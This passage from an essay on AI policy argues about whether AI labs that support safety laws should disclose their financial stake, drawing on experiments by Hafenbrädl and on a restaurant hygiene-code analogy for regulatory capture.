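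A lab that wants credit for supporting a safety law should therefore state, before anyone else does, how much it expects to make from the law. An honest lab has little to lose by doing this. Most people in these experiments did not remain suspicious after such a disclosure, though a moral purist would.

But this reaction is a crude way to catch false claims to virtue. In another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, a resort owner who cares only about money cleans up a beach because tourists want it clean, which also helps wildlife and the local villagers. He scored 6.53 if he truthfully advertised the clean-up, 6.98 if he kept quiet about it, and 7.15 if he had instead modernised his kitchen and pool, which did nothing for the villagers. People who punish him for the true advertisement give him a reason not to clean the beach. Keeping quiet would be worse advice for a lab than for a resort, because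 nobody can check lobbying they haven't heard about.

The effect also depends on the comparison. In an earlier version, the alternative was a private road to a resort in Alaska, and people rated the advertised beach clean-up above the road, 6.68 to 6.09. The clean-up scored lower only after Hafenbrädl adjusted statistically for how beneficial people thought each project was. In nearly all of these experiments, people rated a person or a company in a short story rather than deciding whether a law should pass.

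A lab deserves to lose some trust for hiding its stake in a rule, but not for admitting it. Neither is a reason to vote against the rule. A legislator can compare a lab that profits from a useful law with one that profits just as much without asking for any law. Newman and Cain's volunteers lost their bias when they saw this kind of comparison.

### Who writes the hygiene code?

Kahn defends AI regulation by pointing to restaurants, which still compete under food-safety rules. He repeats a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer rules to follow than someone selling sandwiches in San Francisco, though he adds that California's law has made this less true. Kahn concedes that the big chains have lobbyists and political connections that family restaurants lack. He makes the same argument about the car industry, which a few companies dominate. He doesn't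 think regulation is the main reason for their dominance, and most people are glad that drivers need licenses.

Noah thinks President Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but he doesn't want the labs to design it. Kahn's comparison is a good reply to people who reject any rule that large companies can meet more easily than small ones, but it doesn't answer Noah's objection, because a hygiene code can be worth having even though the biggest chain shouldn't write it. If the chain did write the code, it might require every kitchen to have a $50,000 cooling system that the chain had already installed. Diners would be a little safer, but many small restaurants would close, even though a $200 thermometer might have protected diners just as well.

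Shutting the labs out completely would be a mistake too, because they know things about their models that no one else knows. A legislature can ask them for test results and for objections to a draft, and still have someone else choose the thresholds and appoint the testers. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "a bad joke". Critics of the bill found its worst faults by reading the clauses on who certifies evaluators and what a judge must consider. Those clauses would have been just as bad if a charity had written them, though fewer people might have checked.
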